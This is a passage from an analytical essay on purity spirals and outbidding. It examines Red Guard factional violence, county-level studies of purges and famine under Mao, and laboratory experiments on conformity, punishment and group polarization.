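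The jump in deaths on 26 August also had a more immediate trigger. The day before, Li Wenbo, whom Red Guards had locked up and beaten in his own home, allegedly attacked one of them with a kitchen knife. They killed him at once, and from the next day the city's daily death toll was in the hundreds. Revenge may explain some of that week's killings, though the attackers also knew that the police would not stop them.

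### Three explanations

Anita Chan, Stanley Rosen and Jonathan Unger interviewed former Guangzhou students who had emigrated to Hong Kong, and traced the factions to class background. Walder once held a similar view but challenged it in *Beijing Red Guard Factionalism* (2002) and in later work.

Guobin Yang's work is closest to the idea of outbidding. The Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *The Red Guard Generation and Political Activism in China* summarises his view that young people were acting out a political mythology "that encouraged violence as a way to prove one's revolutionary credentials". They could be sincere in doing so, and a review in Dawn quotes Yang as writing that there was "a unity of performance and reality".

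| Explanation | Why students fought | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Class background | Pupils from favoured and less favoured families were competing for university places | Factions differ in family origin, most clearly where competition is hardest |
| Choices under ambiguity | Similar students guessed differently about the work teams, and then could not afford to lose | Factions have similar members, and the force between them grows with little change in doctrine |
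| Outbidding | Students had to prove their commitment | Acts and demands grow harsher inside a faction, in front of an audience |

The first two mainly address why the Red Guards split and fought one another. Outbidding could also explain why they were so cruel to people who posed no threat to them.

### Who joined which faction

Class background predicted factions fairly well in Guangzhou's secondary schools. Among emigrants who recalled the events years later, those from "red" families had been five times more likely to join the "conservative" faction, and those from less favoured families three times more likely to join the "radical" one. Unger argues that competition for university places turned class differences into factions, because places had become scarcer while admissions gave more weight to class origin. Working-class pupils, fewer of whom were trying to get into university, split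 about evenly. This supports his view, although the evidence depends on the emigrants' memories.

University students had already won their places, and Walder found little sign of a class divide among them. The work team at the Beijing Aeronautics Institute branded more than 200 of its opponents as enemies of the party, and 90 percent of them reportedly came from red families. So did two-thirds of the 892 people branded at the Beijing Foreign Languages Institute. Researchers had often cited Tan Lifu, a high official's son who defended favouritism toward red families, as evidence for the class-based account, but his opponents at Beijing Industrial University were also children of revolutionaries. They complained that the work team cared only about whether people obeyed it.

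Walder relies on wall posters, student newspapers and pamphlets, reports that students compiled from seized files, and later memoirs and university histories. He uses interviews cautiously because documents have often contradicted them. But much of his evidence about the work teams' opponents comes from publications by those opponents, who had strong reason to stress their red origins. The percentages would also be more informative if compared with the share of all students who came from red families.

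Unger objects that the elite Beijing universities were unusual because their student groups had direct links to party leaders. At the secondary school next to Qinghua, the factions largely followed class lines. His interviews about universities in other provinces also suggest divisions by class, or between political activists and students who resented them. Walder accepts that other places may have differed, so the two accounts may each be right about different schools.

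Zheng describes a split between Wang Fan and Kuai Dafu that neither class background nor their experience of the work team explains. The work team had jailed both, and they afterwards joined the same small group, but by 1967 they were on opposite sides. Zheng emphasises their convictions. Kuai's organisation, Jinggangshan, wanted to "smash the old Qinghua completely", while Wang joined the Fourteens, a faction that wanted to bring most of the old officials back. This is good evidence that some students acted on their beliefs, though Zheng relies partly on interviews with former activists, who may prefer to remember themselves as idealists.

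### Proving oneself with a belt

The clearest sign of competition in August 1966 is that people boasted about killing. Early in 1967 a schoolmate asked Liu Tingting, another of Liu Shaoqi's daughters, whether she had really beaten three people to death, as rumour had it. According to Wang, she replied that she had exaggerated because killing was "glorious" at the time. Her father had just fallen from power, so she had reason to deny any murders she had committed. But her excuse would hardly have been believable unless Red Guards had gained respect by killing.

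Some of the violence was a performance. At the secondary school attached to Beijing University, pupils made a pregnant vice-principal, Liu Meide, kneel on a table. One of them put a foot on her back, copying Mao's description of how peasants should treat landlords, and held the pose for a newspaper photographer. The pupil then kicked her to the ground, and her baby died soon after birth.

Red Guards also shamed one another into greater cruelty. In her memoir *Wild Swans*, quoted by ChinaFile, Jung Chang recalls a 17-year-old telling reluctant classmates in Sichuan, "If you are afraid of blood, don't be Red Guards!" The classmates were revolted but did not argue. Red Guards from Beijing enforced their own city's harsher standard when they visited Shanghai. They asked pupils there, "How come you are still so refined?" Then one of them took off her belt and showed the pupils how to whip someone.

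Not all of the violence fits this pattern. Wang lists nine methods of persecution that students used at almost every school. One was parading teachers in tall paper hats, which Mao had described in 1927 as something peasants did to landlords. This suggests that many students were copying a familiar script, as Yang argues, instead of trying to outdo each other. But some pupils did invent new tortures. Others were taking revenge, for example on teachers who had given them bad marks.

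The violence also doesn't fit Habryka's claim that the most insecure members go furthest. In the main cities, the worst attacks came early, at schools for the children of high officials, who had the best political credentials. Pupils from politically suspect families had the most to prove, but the Red Guards usually kept them out. Some insecure pupils did take part. On 25 August, while Red Guards were beating the party secretary of one Beijing school to death, his son hit him with a club. The son later became mentally ill.

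Many Red Guards openly opposed the beatings. A "picket corps" of 50 groups from more than 40 schools announced that it was "absolutely forbidden to beat people". Gittings reports that such opponents were perhaps the majority in Beijing, and that Mao welcomed an early appeal for non-violence from Qinghua. Red Guards could therefore call for moderation in public until Jiang Qing and her allies suppressed the protests. Jiang and her allies probably did more to keep the violence going than pressure from fellow students did, at least where the pickets were strong.

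According to another review in ChinaFile, the early, privileged Red Guards later blamed the violence on lower-class rebels who joined after them. But the killings in Beijing peaked before most of those rebels had organised.

### From slingshots to hand grenades

In the autumn of 1966 the minority faction stormed government ministries to find the officials who had led the work teams. This made them look more radical than the majority, but Walder argues that they mainly wanted to remove the accusations in their files. Mao's allies backed them in October, and the majority collapsed. By early 1967 the winners had split as well. *Fractured Rebellion* explains, in a passage quoted in *New thinking about the Red Guards*, that groups from different schools became competitors when they arrived to take over the same government offices.

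At Qinghua, the milder faction, the Fourteens, grew from about 700 members in mid-April 1967 to some 2,000 by the end of May, although it was defending former officials and accusing Kuai of going too far. If students had mainly admired extremism, they should have moved to the more extreme faction instead. Gittings says the later factions had no genuine ideological differences, while Zheng finds important ones at Qinghua. Outbidding would predict that the two sides kept raising their demands to outdo each other, but they did not do so in either account.

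The fighting escalated anyway. In *Fractured Rebellion*, a short summary of his book for Rorotoko, Walder writes that students were trapped in a struggle where losing was "unthinkable", because losers could face prison or a labour camp. In May 1967 the security minister, Xie Fuzhi, proposed a committee to run Qinghua, with seven seats for Kuai's side and six for the Fourteens. The Fourteens refused because a committee under Kuai's control could have destroyed them. Their leader, Shen Ruhuai, compared them to a fish in a net that Kuai was already tightening, and said they could survive only by breaking out.

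Outbidding did play a part when the factions competed for the approval of leaders outside the university. In August 1967, during protests over Britain's treatment of Hong Kong residents, the Fourteens burned down the British embassy. Many of them had doubts, but according to Zheng they felt pressure to keep up with Jinggangshan. Like Burke's moderate, they escalated to avoid losing credit to a more radical rival.

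The leaders could stop an attack when they objected to the choice of target, but teachers and former landlords had no such protectors. In January 1967 some of Kuai's followers denounced Kang Sheng, an adviser to the group running the Cultural Revolution. Chen Boda, the group's head, telephoned Kuai twice to demand that they stop, and Kuai quickly distanced himself from the attack.

In April 1968 Kuai started what became known as the Hundred Day War. The two sides at Qinghua went from slingshots and spears to revolvers and hand grenades, and one group welded steel plates onto a tractor to make a tank. Ten students died. When Mao's team of workers and soldiers arrived on 27 July, the Fourteens, who were losing, welcomed it. Kuai's side was close to winning and opened fire, killing five of the team and wounding 731.

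Mao summoned the Red Guard leaders the next morning. Kuai had telegraphed him that an unknown "black hand" was behind the intrusion, and Mao told the meeting that he was the black hand. He threatened to wipe out anyone who kept fighting. Workers' teams then took over schools across the country, and the authorities later sent most of the Red Guards to work in the countryside.

Soon after the team arrived, students at Qinghua calmed down and began to worry about their job assignments. Fear of losing explains this well, because neither side could now destroy the other, but an occupation by workers and soldiers would probably have stopped a contest of zeal too. The stronger evidence for Walder is that Mao's earlier orders had failed, although both factions badly wanted his approval.

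Outbidding best explains why some students in August 1966 were crueller than anyone had told them to be, and why they boasted about it. It explains little about how the factions formed or why they took up guns. Rivalry among students also cannot explain the campaign to "cleanse the class ranks" that followed, because officials were back in control by then. According to Unger, that campaign killed close to 40,000 people in Guangdong province alone.

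## Statistical studies of local officials under Mao

Fear, ambition, belief and orders from above all influenced each of the three factions at once, so it is hard to tell from one history how much each mattered. Studies of local government in Mao's China can separate them somewhat better, because they compare hundreds of counties that had the same ruler, ideology and foreign enemies. A national threat cannot explain why officials in one county took more grain from hungry farmers than officials in the next. But these officials belonged to a ruling party, not a faction fighting for power, and they competed to carry out a policy that Mao had already chosen.

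That policy was the Great Leap Forward, which Mao launched in 1958 to raise farm and factory output rapidly. A famine followed from 1959 to 1961. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) cites estimates of 16 to 30 million deaths, while Rothschild's *State Repression and Selective Expression* gives up to 45 million.

### The purge of 1957

Shortly before the Leap, Mao invited the public to criticise the party. The response was much angrier than he expected, and in June 1957 he began the Anti-Rightist Campaign against the critics. *Regime Consolidation, Bureaucratic Compliance, and Political Control in Modern China* (Qian, 2023) reports that the party labelled 552,877 people "rightists". Some lost their rank, and others went to labour camps or prison. Many of the victims were officials, and criticising the state's compulsory purchases of grain was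 one of the surest ways to be labelled a rightist.

Some provinces pursued the campaign much harder than others, and Qian links this to how far Mao trusted their leaders. Before 1949, some leaders had fought in the Red Army, while others had worked undercover in cities held by the Nationalists, the Communists' opponents in the civil war. Mao distrusted the undercover agents because nobody could verify what they had done there. After adjusting for other differences across 27 provinces, Qian found that those led by former agents prosecuted about 40 percent more people relative to their population. Among 544 prominent rightists, those whose cases were handled by former agents were also more likely to be sent to forced labour or prison.

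The leaders of neighbouring Jiangsu and Shanghai illustrate the difference. Jiang Weiqing, who ran Jiangsu, was an old Red Army subordinate of Mao's. By his own account, he told Mao to appoint someone else if Mao wanted rightists punished there. Jiangsu prosecuted the smallest share of its people of any province, and Jiang kept his career. Ke Qingshi, who ran Shanghai, had once been accused of spying for the Nationalists. He told a colleague that prosecuting so many people did no good, but in public he praised the campaign and denounced old acquaintances. Shanghai prosecuted the largest share, and Mao soon promoted Ke to the Politburo.

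Habryka's prediction that the most insecure members go furthest was wrong for the early Red Guards, but it fits these provincial leaders. It may not hold for county leaders. The economist Hanming Fang and others found that more people survived the famine in counties whose leaders came from a weak faction, although these leaders were less likely to keep their positions.

### The harvest race of 1958

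In June 1958 a commune in Henan province announced a record wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes per hectare. Fan and colleagues list the claims that followed. The claimed wheat record rose to 18 tonnes within three days, 33 a week after that, 38 by the end of the month and 64 in September. The claimed rice record rose from 25 tonnes per hectare in July to 453 on 5 September, or 45 kilograms per square metre. Officials called these announcements "launching satellites", after the Soviet Sputnik.

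This was outbidding against a rising standard, since an astonishing claim could look timid within days. Mao praised the records, and the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, printed hundreds of articles about them. He had already removed cautious leaders, including the party chief of Henan. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures overstated their total grain output that year, Jilin by 13 percent and Shandong by 308 percent.

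Xu and Tian (2020), in *Is Lying Contagious?*, used newspaper reports to trace how the practice spread from county to county. It spread mainly between counties that were both geographically and politically close. This is the most direct statistical evidence that officials were responding to one another, although neighbours with political ties may also have felt pressure from the same superiors.

Exaggerated reports increased the grain that villages owed, because the state set delivery quotas according to reported output and claimed 80 to 90 percent of any surplus. Suppose a village grows 300 kilograms of grain per person and owes 60, which leaves 240. If its officials report 500 kilograms and the state takes 80 percent of the nonexistent 200, the village owes another 160 and has 80 left to eat. Like the Soviet police chiefs who requested higher limits, these officials made bids that harmed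 other people. Between 1957 and 1959, the grain taken by the state rose by 40 percent while output fell by 13 percent. When the grain was not there, officials accused farmers of hiding it and searched their homes.

Fan and colleagues have indirect evidence that officials knew harvests were worse than they reported. In 1959, provincial governments were already selling more grain back to peasants in the provinces where the famine was worst. The central government did not start taking less grain from those provinces until 1961, and meanwhile exported grain and cut the area sown. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provincial governments knew about the famine and the central government did not. If so, belief in the great harvest cannot explain why provincial leaders kept reporting it, though it may partly explain Mao's decisions.

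Orders from above also caused much of the damage. From 1958 the central government set grain yield targets for most counties according to their location, and all the targets seem to have been unrealistic. Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, compared counties near the boundaries between target zones. They estimate that a target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960. An official who seized too much grain could therefore have been trying to meet an unrealistic target rather than to outdo his neighbours.

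### Comparing counties before and after 1958

*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) examines whether the purge of 1957 made the surviving officials harsher. The draft described here circulated in March 2025, and *Comparative Political Studies* published a later version in 2026. The researchers used official county histories, known as gazetteers, to find the number of purge victims in 1,389 of China's roughly 2,000 counties. The average was 180 per county.

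They then followed each county from 1954 to 1961. One outcome was over-extraction, which they defined as leaving less than 165 kilograms of grain per person per year, roughly what an inactive adult needs to avoid hunger. The other was the death rate. Simplified, their equation is:

outcome = *β* × (purge × Leap) + county + year + other factors

Here *purge* is the logarithm of the number of victims in a county, and *Leap* is 1 from 1958 to 1961 and 0 before. The county term controls for permanent features of a county, such as poor soil, and the year term controls for anything that affected the whole country at once. So *β* measures how much more the outcome worsened during the Leap in heavily purged counties than in lightly purged ones.

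*β* was 0.080 for over-extraction and 0.054 for the logarithm of the death rate. A county at the 25th percentile had 55 victims and one at the 75th had 226, a difference of about 1.41 in logarithms. Moving from the first to the second therefore raised the probability of over-extraction by 0.11, compared with an average of about 0.5, and raised famine mortality by about 8 percent, from 26 to 28 deaths per thousand in a famine year.

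Two of their checks make the result more believable. Heavily and lightly purged counties had followed similar paths before 1957. The result also held in counties that changed their party secretary during the Leap, so it does not depend on the same zealous secretary running both the purge and the grain collection.

A third check is less convincing. He and Wu found no similar effect from two campaigns of the early 1950s, one against "counter-revolutionaries" and one against corruption, and inferred that the 1957 purge mattered because it had punished dissent over grain. But far fewer counties have records of the earlier campaigns. Only 260 have usable figures for both the anti-corruption drive and the 1957 purge, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

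Another difficulty, suggested by Qian's findings, is that the severity of the purge and the severity of the famine could be correlated even if the purge frightened nobody. An insecure provincial leader might have pushed his counties to find more rightists and later to deliver more grain. The adjustments He and Wu make for several characteristics of provincial leaders reduce this problem but may not remove it.

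The comparison also cannot detect any fear that all officials shared, because the year term absorbs it. News of the purge reached officials everywhere, so the 8 percent, which measures only differences between counties, could be far too small as an estimate of the purge's effect on the whole country.

### Counties on either side of an old front line

He and Wu's second method is a regression discontinuity, which compares places just on either side of a line on the assumption that they are otherwise alike. The line here separates the areas the Communists held before 1949, including much of northern China, from the counties they took later. The Communists had already purged their enemies in the areas they held first, and the counties they took later had more victims in 1957. He and Wu argue that which side of the final line a county fell on was close to random, because the front moved back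 and forth with the fighting.

The researchers used the date of land reform to indicate when the Communists gained control, and compared counties in seven provinces, with 129 to 207 counties in each test. Counties just on the later side had about twice as many purge victims, and their death rate in 1960 was about 22 percent higher. If the purge alone caused the difference in deaths, their estimate implies that an increase from 55 to 226 victims would nearly double the 1960 death rate.

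That effect is very large compared with 8 percent. The two figures cover different years and counties, but the gap would also make sense if counties on either side of the old front line differed in more than their purge rates. After the war, for example, the Communists sent northern officials to help run the areas they had just conquered. In *Social Embeddedness, Local Officials and China's Great Famine*, Hu, Yao and You (2023) found significantly lower famine mortality in counties whose officials came from the region, partly because those officials collected grain more flexibly. Having outsiders in office might therefore explain some of the deaths on the side conquered later. The border comparison supports the claim that purges raised mortality, but not an estimate of how much.

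### Frightened survivors or new officials

A purge can make officials harsher by frightening those who remain or by replacing the others. Montagnes and Wolton's model separates these incentive and selection effects. In their study, He and Wu favour the explanation based on fear. They collected 1,888 record yields that the *People's Daily* had reported from 865 counties, and found that heavily purged counties were more likely to announce one. But going from 55 to 226 victims raised the chance in a given year by only about 2 percentage points, and the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard in one of the two versions of their analysis. Editors in Beijing also helped decide which claims to print.

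Local records give better evidence of fear. In Wuwei county in Anhui, where people were already going hungry, officials confiscated small stores of grain from villagers' homes. According to History Today's *Famine Within Reach*, the historians Shuji Cao and Bin Yang found that these officials feared dismissal, labour camps and torture.

He and Wu give three reasons for thinking that replacement mattered little. The number of victims was less than 8 percent of the number of party members in a county. Officials often chose victims arbitrarily to fill a quota, so the replacements were probably no more loyal. And heavily purged counties did not change their party secretaries more often or bring in more secretaries from the north.

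The second reason is hard to reconcile with He and Wu's account of the campaign, in which criticism of grain policy was the main ground for calling someone a rightist. If that is right, the purge removed the people most likely to object when the quotas became impossible, and a county could fall silent after losing only a few of them. This would be a forced version of evaporative cooling. The data on party secretaries cannot rule it out, because most of the victims held lower posts. He and Wu acknowledge that they cannot measure the two effects separately.

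Selection may have mattered more near the top. History Today reports that 33 of 97 appointments between 1956 and 1958 went to men who had skipped the normal promotion process. Dali Yang, a scholar of the famine, found that some of them held critical posts during the Leap and raised the death toll.

### A disputed finding about ambition

Officials might also have seized grain to win promotion. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provincial leaders by their rank in the party's Central Committee. Full members had far more privileges and power than alternate members, but little hope of rising to the Politburo. Alternates therefore had more to gain from pleasing Mao. Kung and Chen reported that provinces led by alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3 percent higher, and about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people.

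Other researchers, including He and Wu, cited the article widely, but its numbers are no longer safe to use. The editors of *American Political Science Review* warned in a 2023 expression of concern, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, that the article may contain misreported models and wrongly calculated indicators that "make the core findings unreliable". The original data are unavailable, so researchers cannot simply rerun the analysis. The editors referred readers to two re-examinations from 2014, one by Kung and the other a critique by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao that considers political loyalty alongside career incentives.

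Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, found that among leaders ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership, the gap in grain procurement was three times the average gap between the two groups. This would be expected if ambition drove procurement, because an alternate just below the line was closest to promotion. But China had fewer than thirty provinces, so very few leaders can have been near the line, and one or two of them could change the result. Kung was also re-examining his own claim.

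Ambition remains a plausible motive, but there is no trustworthy estimate of how much it mattered. It is also hard to separate from fear. Ke Qingshi had reason to be zealous both because his past looked suspicious and because he could win a seat in the Politburo.

### What the county records may hide

About a third of the counties have no figure for purge victims, and censorship is a likely reason. He and Wu write that the gaps are unrelated to the county characteristics they could observe. But in their appendix, counties with fewer party members per head were significantly more likely to lack a figure. Counties with higher death rates in 1958 and 1959 were also slightly more likely to lack one, though chance could explain that.

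When He and Wu filled the gaps with estimates from nearby counties, the effect on mortality more than doubled. This suggests that omitting the missing counties had not exaggerated their result, but the inference depends on counties with censored records having resembled their neighbours. The estimates would be unreliable if censors hid the figures precisely where the purge had been unusually severe.

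The link between purges and famine deaths could also reflect candour, since a county willing to publish a high number of purge victims may also have been willing to admit more famine deaths. He and Wu have a good answer to this. They took most death rates from provincial statistics instead of the county histories, and they counted the survivors of each year's births in the 2000 census, which county officials in 1960 could not have influenced. In counties with 226 victims, the groups born during the Leap were about 5 percent smaller than one would expect from counties with 55.

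## Laboratory experiments on conformity, enforcement and group discussion

Historians rarely know both what an official like Ke Qingshi said about a purge in public and what he thought of it in private. In a laboratory, researchers can compare public and private judgements by asking some people to answer in front of a group and others to answer the same question in secret.

In 1951 Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth, after several of his helpers had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the students' answers were wrong too. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, went further and tested whether people who had given in to a group would then turn against someone who had not. Willer and Macy had also worked on the computer simulation of false enforcement, which assumed that people behave this way.

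### Two identical wines and an unreadable essay

In the first experiment, 51 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and wine C was the same wine with vinegar added. Each student sat at a computer and saw the grades of five other tasters, all simulated. Four of them gave A high grades and B very low ones, mostly lower than their grades for C. The student graded the wines next, and then the fifth simulated taster gave A and B the same top grade.

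Everyone then graded the others' skill as tasters. Half the students graded anonymously, while the rest believed that they had to go first and that the group would see their grades.

Of the 51 students, 27 had rated B below A. These students marked the dissenter lower than they marked the tasters who had agreed with the group when their marks were public, but higher when their marks were private. The other students preferred the dissenter in both conditions. The conformists' public marks therefore look like false enforcement.

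The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from only about a dozen conformists in each condition, and some of the 27 may have sincerely preferred A. Another 11 students rated B above A, although nobody had suggested it, so people evidently taste differences between identical wines. If 11 of the 27 would have preferred A without any pressure, only about 16 students conformed. But sincere tasters would make false enforcement harder to detect, and they cannot explain why the conformists judged the dissenter differently in public.

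In the second experiment, 76 students graded a deliberately meaningless essay that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to embarrass academic journals. Willer and colleagues attributed it to a prize-winning Harvard philosopher. The 16 students who graded it anonymously gave it between a C-minus and a D-plus on average. The other 60, who graded it after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it about a B-minus on average. A sixth reader then criticised it. Students who had praised the essay rated its other admirers above the critic when grading in public, but rated both about equally in private.

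Students who had not praised the essay also took a stronger position in public, favouring the critic more than similar students did in private. They had not conformed, so they had no insincerity to hide. An audience may make people stand more firmly by whatever they have already said. This would explain some of the conformists' behaviour too, and the experiments cannot easily separate this effect from a wish to look sincere.

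The students also would not go along with everything. In a pilot with 18 people, they ignored the simulated tasters' praise for the vinegar wine. Willer and colleagues infer that people may need to be somewhat unsure of their own view before weak pressure can move them. The pressure here was weak, since students risked nothing worse than a bad grade from strangers, and they could criticise the dissenter without penalty. Willer and colleagues expect more false enforcement in religious or military groups, whose members depend on one another's approval, and less where people who punish others suffer for it. Members of a revolutionary faction depend strongly on one another, and their punishments mostly hurt somebody else, so both predictions imply more false enforcement there, but nobody can ethically test them with real threats.

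### Whether observers believe the enforcer

Punishing a dissenter works as a signal of commitment only if observers believe it. In their third experiment, Willer and colleagues told 45 students about a person, A, who had publicly praised the meaningless essay. Half the students learned that A had then rated a fellow admirer's competence at 8 out of 10 and a critic's at 3, while the other half learned that A had given both a 5. The students guessed what A had written about the essay in an earlier, confidential questionnaire. Those who learned that A had punished the critic put A's private opinion at 7.7 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for the others, and were less inclined to suspect A of pretending.

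This is odd, because many of those who punish may be hiding something, and observers could work that out, as some Maoists did during the Cultural Revolution. According to a memoir by Nien Cheng, they compared the members of one official advisory body to radishes, red outside but white inside. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) argue that observers in the earlier experiment trusted A because somebody had asked A to rate the others. Anyone who must give an opinion and declines to condemn a dissenter seems to take the dissenter's side, but observers may wonder why someone spoke if he could have stayed silent.

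They tested this with stories about six new college students discussing whether to ban alcohol on campus. Five opposed a ban in public. An administrator dropped the other student's anonymous questionnaire, and everyone saw that he wanted a ban. The administrator then announced that two of the questionnaires had favoured a ban, so one of the five was lying. In the version with a high risk of accusation, the exposed student added that he was fairly sure he knew who it was. Student 6, one of the five, either condemned the exposed student's opinion or did not. In some versions, the administrator had asked him to judge it.

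About 1,080 Americans each read one version online and rated, from 1 to 10, how likely it was that Student 6 secretly wanted the ban.

| Situation | He condemned the dissenter | He did not |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for his view, high risk of accusation | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Not asked, high risk of accusation | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Asked for his view, low risk of accusation | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Not asked, low risk of accusation | 4.5 | 5.5 |

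Condemning the dissenter made Student 6 look more sincere whenever he had been asked. He looked less sincere if he condemned the dissenter unasked when he had reason to fear exposure. When he faced little risk of accusation, speaking up unasked did not make him look less sincere, and it made him look more sincere if he gave a principle as his reason.

In one follow-up test, however, a student under threat of accusation interrupted only to say how much he was enjoying the discussion. Readers suspected him even more than they suspected the student who condemned the dissenter. Some of the suspicion may therefore fall on anyone who draws attention to himself while people are looking for a culprit.

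Kim and Zuckerman Sivan conclude that groups may often punish too little, because members fear looking guilty. But they did not observe anyone deciding whether to punish, and they acknowledge that accusations multiplied in the Cultural Revolution even though making them aroused suspicion. The histories suggest that this was partly because silence was also risky. In the story, a silent student can claim that he didn't notice the offence or didn't realise it mattered. Soviet officials lost that excuse once the party began to punish insufficient vigilance. Revolutionary parties also often made people take a position, as Stalin did with his ballot on Tukhachevsky. By the logic of these experiments, Budennyi's yes vote protected him, but his unrequested remark about "scum" could have made a wary reader wonder why he added it.

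### Punishment as evidence of good character

Many punishers are sincere. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) explains why observers may be right to trust them. Its model assumes that trustworthy people are more likely than exploitative ones to have little to lose by punishing selfish people, for example because they have more allies to protect them from retaliation.

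To see how punishing can signal trustworthiness, suppose you meet 500 trustworthy and 500 exploitative strangers. You gain 1 by trusting a trustworthy one and lose 2 by trusting an exploitative one. Suppose also that 40 percent of the trustworthy and 10 percent of the exploitative lose little by punishing, and only those people punish. If you trust all the punishers, you gain 200 from the trustworthy and lose 100 to the exploitative, for a net gain of 100. If you trust only the people who don't punish, you gain 300 and lose 900, for a net loss of 600.

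Now suppose people can also help a victim, and that helping is easy for 90 percent of the trustworthy and 10 percent of the exploitative. Only 20 trustworthy punishers would fail to help, compared with 45 exploitative ones. Trusting punishers who don't help would now leave you 70 worse off on balance, so punishment by itself loses its value as a signal once a better one is available.

Jordan and colleagues tested the model in an online game. A participant could pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share money with somebody else. A second participant, who knew what the first had done, then decided how much money to entrust to the first. The experimenters tripled this sum, and the first participant chose how much to give back. When punishing was the only signal, punishers received 16 percentage points more of the other player's money than non-punishers. They also gave back 8 points more,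 so the trust was justified.

Other participants could punish and, separately, share their own money. In this version, the share who punished fell from 41 to 30 percent, and the extra trust punishers received fell from 16 points to 4. Punishers also no longer gave back more than others did. Sharing was a strong signal in both versions. Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021), in *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, reached a similar conclusion from 24 studies with more than 21,000 participants. Observers, even punitive ones, preferred to cooperate with people who compensated victims over people who punished offenders.

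The punishers in this game were more honest than those in the wine experiment, probably because they paid for the punishment themselves and were defending a norm against selfishness that most people share. A revolutionary who denounces a colleague may do neither. The results also suggest that a group can reduce punishment by giving its members a better way to prove themselves. That is hard during a purge, because people who help the accused look like accomplices.

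### Punishing in front of one's own side

Later experiments were more political, asking people to act against someone their own party disliked. Jordan and Kteily (2023), in *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, asked American Democrats and Republicans to consider real online petitions. One petition shown to Democrats demanded that a university fire a professor over racist comments. The petition shown to Republicans asked Amazon to remove merchandise with the slogan "Blue Lives Murder". Before deciding, participants could read news articles presenting the other side. A fellow party member would then divide 50 cents with them.

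On a 100-point scale, Democrats rated people who signed 24 points more positively than people who did not, and Republicans rated them 22 points more positively. But they also cared how people had reached their decision. Democrats rated someone who signed after spending little time on the opposing articles about 6 points more loyal than someone who had spent longer on them, but 16 points less fair and 11 points less competent, and their overall opinion of the careless signer was lower. Republicans reacted in the same way, though less strongly. Strong partisans minded carelessness less than weak partisans did, but even they did not prefer it.

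Participants were also more likely to sign when they believed that a strong partisan would see their decision. The share who signed rose from 19 to 30 percent among Democrats and from 15 to 25 percent among Republicans. With a weakly partisan audience, the increases were only 4 or 5 points and could have been due to chance. Some of the additional signers in front of strong partisans had not opened any opposing article. More participants opened the articles when the audience could also see whether they had done so.

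This partly contradicts the idea that the least reflective accuser wins a purity spiral. People may gain more by looking fair as well as loyal, if their audience values fairness. Soviet officials who asked for evidence risked looking like protectors of the accused, so trying to be fair could make them seem disloyal.

In *Punitive but Discerning*, Jordan and Kteily (2024) examined cases in which the accused might not deserve punishment. Across eight studies with 15,472 Americans, being observed made people more punitive even when the case was doubtful. An audience increased punishment in clear cases at least as much as in doubtful ones, so it did not make people less discerning.

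This work also provides better evidence of false enforcement than the wine tasting does, because the researchers asked people directly what they thought. In one study, Democrats could give 30 cents to a group campaigning against a biologist accused of sexual harassment. According to the supplement to *Punitive but discerning*, an audience raised the share who gave money by 5 percentage points even among those who found the case against him weakest. The effect was largest, as much as 18 points, among people who were already partly persuaded. Being observed made people harsher but usually did not change how far they thought the accused deserved punishment.

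### Group discussion and the severity of juries

People in the experiments so far reacted to a group but hardly talked to it, and discussion can move opinions too. In 1961 James Stoner, a student at MIT, found that groups chose riskier options than their members had chosen alone. Later researchers found that the shift was not always toward risk. Discussion tends to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarization.

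The experiment most relevant to purges studied how groups decide on punishment. For *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman organised more than 3,000 American citizens into over 500 mock juries of six. Each juror wrote down a private judgement about a company accused of harming someone, and the jury then discussed the case and tried to agree. Some juries rated how severely to punish the company on a scale from 0 to 8. Those that began on the severe side became more severe, and those that began on the lenient side became more lenient.

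Other juries set a penalty in dollars, which has no upper limit and so meets the first of Haynes's two conditions for a purity spiral. These juries generally ended above the median of their members' first judgements. In 27 percent of them, the final award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had first proposed. A single discussion sometimes took a group beyond its most extreme original member, which expelling moderates could never do. Schkade and his co-authors attributed the upward movement to a rhetorical imbalance, in which the juror arguing for more money had the easier case to make.

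Psychologists have two main explanations for polarization. The first is that members hear new arguments. If most of them already favour severity, most of the arguments they exchange will too, and each member will hear some he had not considered. The second is that members compare themselves with each other. They want to hold the approved position at least as firmly as the average member, so when they discover that others are closer to it than they thought, they move towards it. Only the second explanation resembles outbidding, because it involves a moving standard. The first could make a group of honest people more extreme even if none cared about status.

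To separate the effects of arguments and social comparison, researchers have told participants where others stand without giving them any reasons, or given them reasons without the positions. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of these studies found that both processes contributed. The average correlation with the shift was about 0.75 for arguments and 0.44 for comparison. If the same holds in factions, persuasion does more than rivalry to make members extreme. But the experiments may understate comparison, since participants had no standing to lose and would not see each other again, whereas a Jacobin who was less radical than average could be expelled and later executed.

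Polarization also depends on how a discussion is run. In a Finnish experiment that Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund published in 2019, like-minded people discussed the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups that talked freely became more extreme, while groups with a facilitator and rules of discussion did not. All these groups met briefly, so the experiments show only one step of a possible spiral. We cannot tell from them whether the same people would move as far again from their new position the following week.

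### Telling people what the others want

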